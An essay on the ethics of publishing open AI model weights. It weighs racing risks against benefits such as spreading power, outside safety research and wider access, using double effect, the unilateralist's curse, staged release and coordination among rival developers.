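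Someone can also publish weights to speed up AI without wishing anyone harm, though they may be badly wrong about the benefits of speed. Bostrom noted that nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligent AI would greatly reduce the death rate, people alive today have a strong interest in getting it early. About 60 million people die each year, so on that assumption a four-month delay would mean up to 20 million deaths that could have been prevented. But someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care much more about whether the AI is safe than about when it arrives.

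### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. The usual illustration compares two pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill some people who live nearby. The other kills the same number of people to frighten their government into surrender. According to the doctrine, the first pilot may be justified and the second is not.

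An act with a bad effect has to meet four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent aims at the good effect and not at the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A company that publishes weights to get help from outsiders, and foresees that a rival might shorten its tests, meets the second and third conditions. If it instead publishes them so that a rival will panic and launch a faulty product, it fails the third, because the rival's haste is the company's means of winning. Nothing suggests that Meta or DeepSeek had such a plan.

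The case of a company that wants to speed up the whole field is harder. If advanced AI arrives four months sooner, safety researchers have four months less to prepare, so it seems strange to say that the company intended the first and merely foresaw the second. The philosopher Philippa Foot raised the same difficulty in 1967 with a story about explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the exit. If they blew him up with dynamite, almost nobody would accept that they intended only to clear the exit, not to kill him. Faster AI and weaker preparation are not quite as closely linked, because safety research could speed up too, and the company's claim is more believable if it helped that happen.

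Other critics reject the doctrine altogether. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argued that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the agent's intentions. Suppose two companies publish equally capable models on the same day, with the same effects, but one wants to help students and the other wants to ruin a competitor. A regulator deciding whether to allow the releases would have no obvious reason to treat them differently. But Scanlon thought that intentions do matter to blame, because they show a person's attitude towards others. This view seems right for open releases. A hostile motive doesn't make a justified release wrong, but it can make a company more blameworthy for a release that was already wrong.

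Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce the harm to them, even at some risk to themselves. This added requirement is easier to check than anyone's motives. A releaser that takes it seriously would test its model before publishing it and consider less risky ways to share it. Meta gave little public sign of doing so with Llama 4. Özcan and colleagues point out that it published no assessment of the model against its own safety framework. OpenAI did better with gpt-oss. It postponed the release and trained the model for malicious tasks to find out how dangerous it could become. But these tests concerned misuse and could not have shown how rivals would respond.

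### Keeping AI out of a few hands

The fourth condition involves the reasons for publishing, many of which appear in the July 2026 letter that Microsoft and more than 200 other organisations signed. Several signatories have a commercial interest in open models. AMD and Intel, like Nvidia, sell chips that run them, Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to them, and DoorDash uses them. But the signatories also include non-profit groups such as the Linux Foundation, as well as Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. The commercial interests are a reason to check the letter's arguments, but they do not justify dismissing them.

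The most ambitious argument concerns power:

1. It would be dangerous or unjust for a few companies to control advanced AI.
2. Open weights substantially reduce that control.
3. No less risky method would reduce it as much.

Many critics of open weights accept the first premise. NTIA saw a possible drift towards monopoly because Meta expected to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. The letter's signatories add that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

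The second premise is more doubtful, because it depends on what the companies control. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open weights spread the power to decide how a model may behave. NTIA cited their paper when it concluded that markets for products built on AI models may become more competitive. But it warned that open weights can create an appearance of competition while a few companies still hold most of the chips and skilled staff.

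Seger and colleagues distinguish influence over how people develop AI, who uses it, who profits from it and who governs it. They found that publishing models does the most to spread influence over development and the least to spread influence over governance. A private company still decides for everyone whether to publish. A release can even strengthen the company, which can put outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

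This argument and the charge about racing both depend partly on how much open weights affect the frontier. If they hardly affect it, they neither tighten the race there nor loosen the leading companies' hold on the best models. If they bring new developers to the frontier, they do both. It is therefore hard to claim that a release had one of these effects at the frontier and deny that it had the other. The defence is strongest for a release that mainly helps people who build products and have no prospect of training a frontier model. Llama 2 fits this better than R1, which helped lead more Chinese developers to release their models openly.

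Spreading power also has a drawback when everyone would be better off slowing down. As Bostrom pointed out, agreement is harder to reach when more people hold a dangerous technology, and a single holdout may be enough to cause the harm.

### Letting outsiders study safety

Open weights let outsiders do safety research that requires access to a model's internals. They may also find problems that the developer missed or preferred not to publish. If their findings reduce the danger by more than the release increases it, the release was justified.

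If a release cuts the time before a dangerous system arrives from 60 months to 56, it must make safety researchers about 7% more productive for them to get the same amount of work done (60 ÷ 56 ≈ 1.07). A gain of that size seems possible from a strong model when many academics can't otherwise study one, but it is much less plausible from the tenth open model of similar quality.

Seger and colleagues replied that much of this work doesn't need a public release. Researchers can test a model's answers, and often fine-tune it, through an ordinary paid interface. They added that in 2023 the methods for studying models' internal workings were too immature for the largest models anyway, and many academics lacked the chips to run those models.

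The case of GPT-2 partly supports each side. OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research organisations, including Cornell University, where researchers studied how easily machine-written text deceives people. The arrangement worked, but it took extensive negotiation. Vanya Cohen, who had helped to recreate the model as a student at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop anyone from copying it.

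### Lower prices and wider access

Open weights make AI much cheaper. They also let a hospital keep patients' data on its own computers, or a small community adapt a model to a language that large companies ignore. These benefits are already visible, whereas nobody has yet measured any harm from the AI race.

People who can download a model for free may still be unable to afford to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B requires at least $200,000 worth of chips, and DeepSeek-V3 about $256,000 worth. Most people therefore use large open models through a company that hosts them. A cheap closed model would serve them almost as well, except that its developer might later raise the price or withdraw it.

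People can also benefit from a system without using it themselves. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that discovers drugs but could also design poisons. A trusted laboratory could run it and share the medicines. This would work well for a few dangerous specialised systems, but a general assistant is useful largely because people can apply it to their own problems.

### The freedom to compete

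Companies don't normally need a special reason to compete, just as a bakery doesn't need one to lower its prices. According to this defence, DeepSeek was entitled to publish R1, and OpenAI was responsible for its own response.

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that such competition is acceptable because it usually benefits the rest of society through lower prices and better goods. This reasoning therefore doesn't justify profits made by harming outsiders, for instance by polluting a river. A race in which laboratories skip safety tests similarly puts outsiders at risk.

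But the laboratory that skips its tests is the one that shifts the risk onto the public, so under Heath's principle it is the first to blame. The releaser would also be to blame if it had skipped tests that it owed the public, or had published mainly because it expected a reckless response. Otherwise, ordinary competition is a good defence.

The letter's signatories ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" and treat rivalry as a benefit throughout, but they do not discuss whether competition might reduce safety. Their argument is persuasive about prices and choice, but it doesn't answer the charge about racing.

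### Irreversibility and consent

Even the signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it has released them. Waiting for more information is more valuable when a decision is irreversible. Suppose a release is worth 10 if it proves harmless and does damage of 100 if it proves harmful, and the chance of harm is 5%. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 4.5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). If three months of tests would reveal whether the release is harmful, at a cost of 1, testing first has an expected value of 8.5 (0.95 × 10 − 1). The company should therefore wait, even though publishing immediately also has a positive expected value.

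This reasoning applies to misuse more than to racing. Developers can test whether a model helps people build weapons, but not how rivals will react to it. Old weights also affect a race less as newer models surpass them, while a recipe for a dangerous virus remains just as dangerous. However, competitors keep what they learned from the release.

The other objection is that open releases endanger people who never agreed to them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that, without much better safeguards and standards, each new open-weight model is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public".

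Nobody can ask the whole world for permission, and closed laboratories don't either. We accept that drivers and factories put strangers at some risk when those strangers share in the benefits and have some say, through the law, in how much risk others may impose. Open releases largely share the benefits, since anyone may use the model, but they give the people at risk little say because each developer decides for itself what is safe enough. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable tests. The objection about consent is therefore best directed at the lack of common rules, and it applies to closed models too.

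### Staged and structured access

A releaser can't justify open weights by pointing to their benefits if a less risky method would have secured most of them. Seger and colleagues describe several such methods.

| Method | What outsiders gain | What they lack | What rivals gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Use of the model, and tests of its answers | The weights, and independence from the developer | A chance to measure it, and perhaps distil it |
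| Research interface | Fine-tuning and deeper tests | Freedom to choose their own experiments | Little |
| Download for approved people | Nearly everything, for those people | Access for everyone else | Little, unless it leaks |
| Staged release | Everything, eventually | Time | The same help, but later |

Meta had chosen the third method for LLaMA, and it failed within about a week. Seger and colleagues recommend vetting recipients carefully and, where feasible, marking each copy so that the developer can trace a leak. Such measures might deter a leaker, but the developer still could not recall the files after a leak.

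Staged release has a better record. OpenAI found little evidence of misuse during GPT-2's nine-month staged release and then published the full model. But the same schedule would lose more of a release's benefit now. R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out, and another nine months would have left it about 400 days behind and much less useful. A three-month delay would have put it about 220 days behind, which would have kept more of the benefit and still allowed time for tests. Seger and colleagues also warn that a developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

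*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that developers can't favour friendly testers. No such board existed for Llama or R1. The developers could still have arranged outside tests themselves, and a developer that never considered this has a weaker defence than one that considered it and had reasons to refuse.

### Three kinds of release

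A release well behind the frontier is the easiest to defend. Llama 2 was far less capable than GPT-4, so it posed little threat to the leading developers, and many users benefited from it. The publisher of such a model would be to blame for intensifying the race only in unusual circumstances, for instance if it knew that a reckless, well-funded developer lacked just such a model. It would also matter if the accompanying paper was closer to the frontier than the weights. R1 trailed the best closed models, for example, but DeepSeek explained a training method that OpenAI had kept secret.

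None of the three events involved the leading model. Llama 3.1 came closest, trailing the leader by 71 days. If a developer with a six-month lead published its best weights, every developer with enough chips would catch up immediately, and nobody else could have caused this. The leader would therefore need a much stronger justification, perhaps that defenders urgently needed the model or that one company's control of it had become dangerous. It would be blameworthy if it had good evidence that rivals would respond by cutting safety work, and if hosted access or a few months' delay would have provided most of the benefits.

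A company that would have earned more by staying closed can at least say that it didn't publish out of greed. DeepSeek may have given up some earnings by publishing R1's weights, but by Liang's account it sacrificed little. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek put R1's earnings from paid access at about $562,000 a day, with a profit of 545% on its costs. Because the weights were public, other hosts could take some of those customers. But Liang had said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and earned respect for it. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he told investors in 2026 that openness and revenue were compatible.

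A release made out of generosity can also be unsafe. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If several well-meaning people can each take an irreversible step, the most optimistic of them will decide for all. Suppose five developers hold a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one publishes it is 67%. A generous developer would be blameworthy if it knew that most informed people thought the release harmful and went ahead without finding out why.

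Consulting others can help developers decide whether to release a model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 in 2019 and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

### When rivals do not refrain

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people are not obliged to follow moral rules that nobody else follows, because doing so would make them prey to others. AI companies make a similar argument against pausing research while their rivals continue.

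The point is weaker when applied to publishing weights. A company that keeps its weights private misses any help outsiders would have given it, but doesn't otherwise fall behind in research. It may lose customers who insist on open models, and a trailing company may lose more than a leader. These losses matter, but they don't make the company prey to its rivals. So a company can have a duty not to publish even when rivals won't promise the same, provided its restraint would achieve something.

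Withholding a model well behind the frontier often achieves nothing, because people can download something as good elsewhere. The releaser's duty is then only to test the model and publish it carefully. If nobody else can match the model, withholding it delays the harm until others catch up, and the duty to withhold it can apply in full.

Rivals may also be more willing to hold back than they seem. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It reported that several organisations had built systems capable of training a model as large as the biggest GPT-2, but none had publicly released one. That restraint ended soon afterwards, when students at Brown published a similar model. The companies that now lead the field have far more money at stake than those researchers did.

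A developer that doubts its rivals will hold back could announce that it will keep a model's weights private for, say, six months as long as others with comparable models do the same. If they refuse, it has lost little, because it can still publish.
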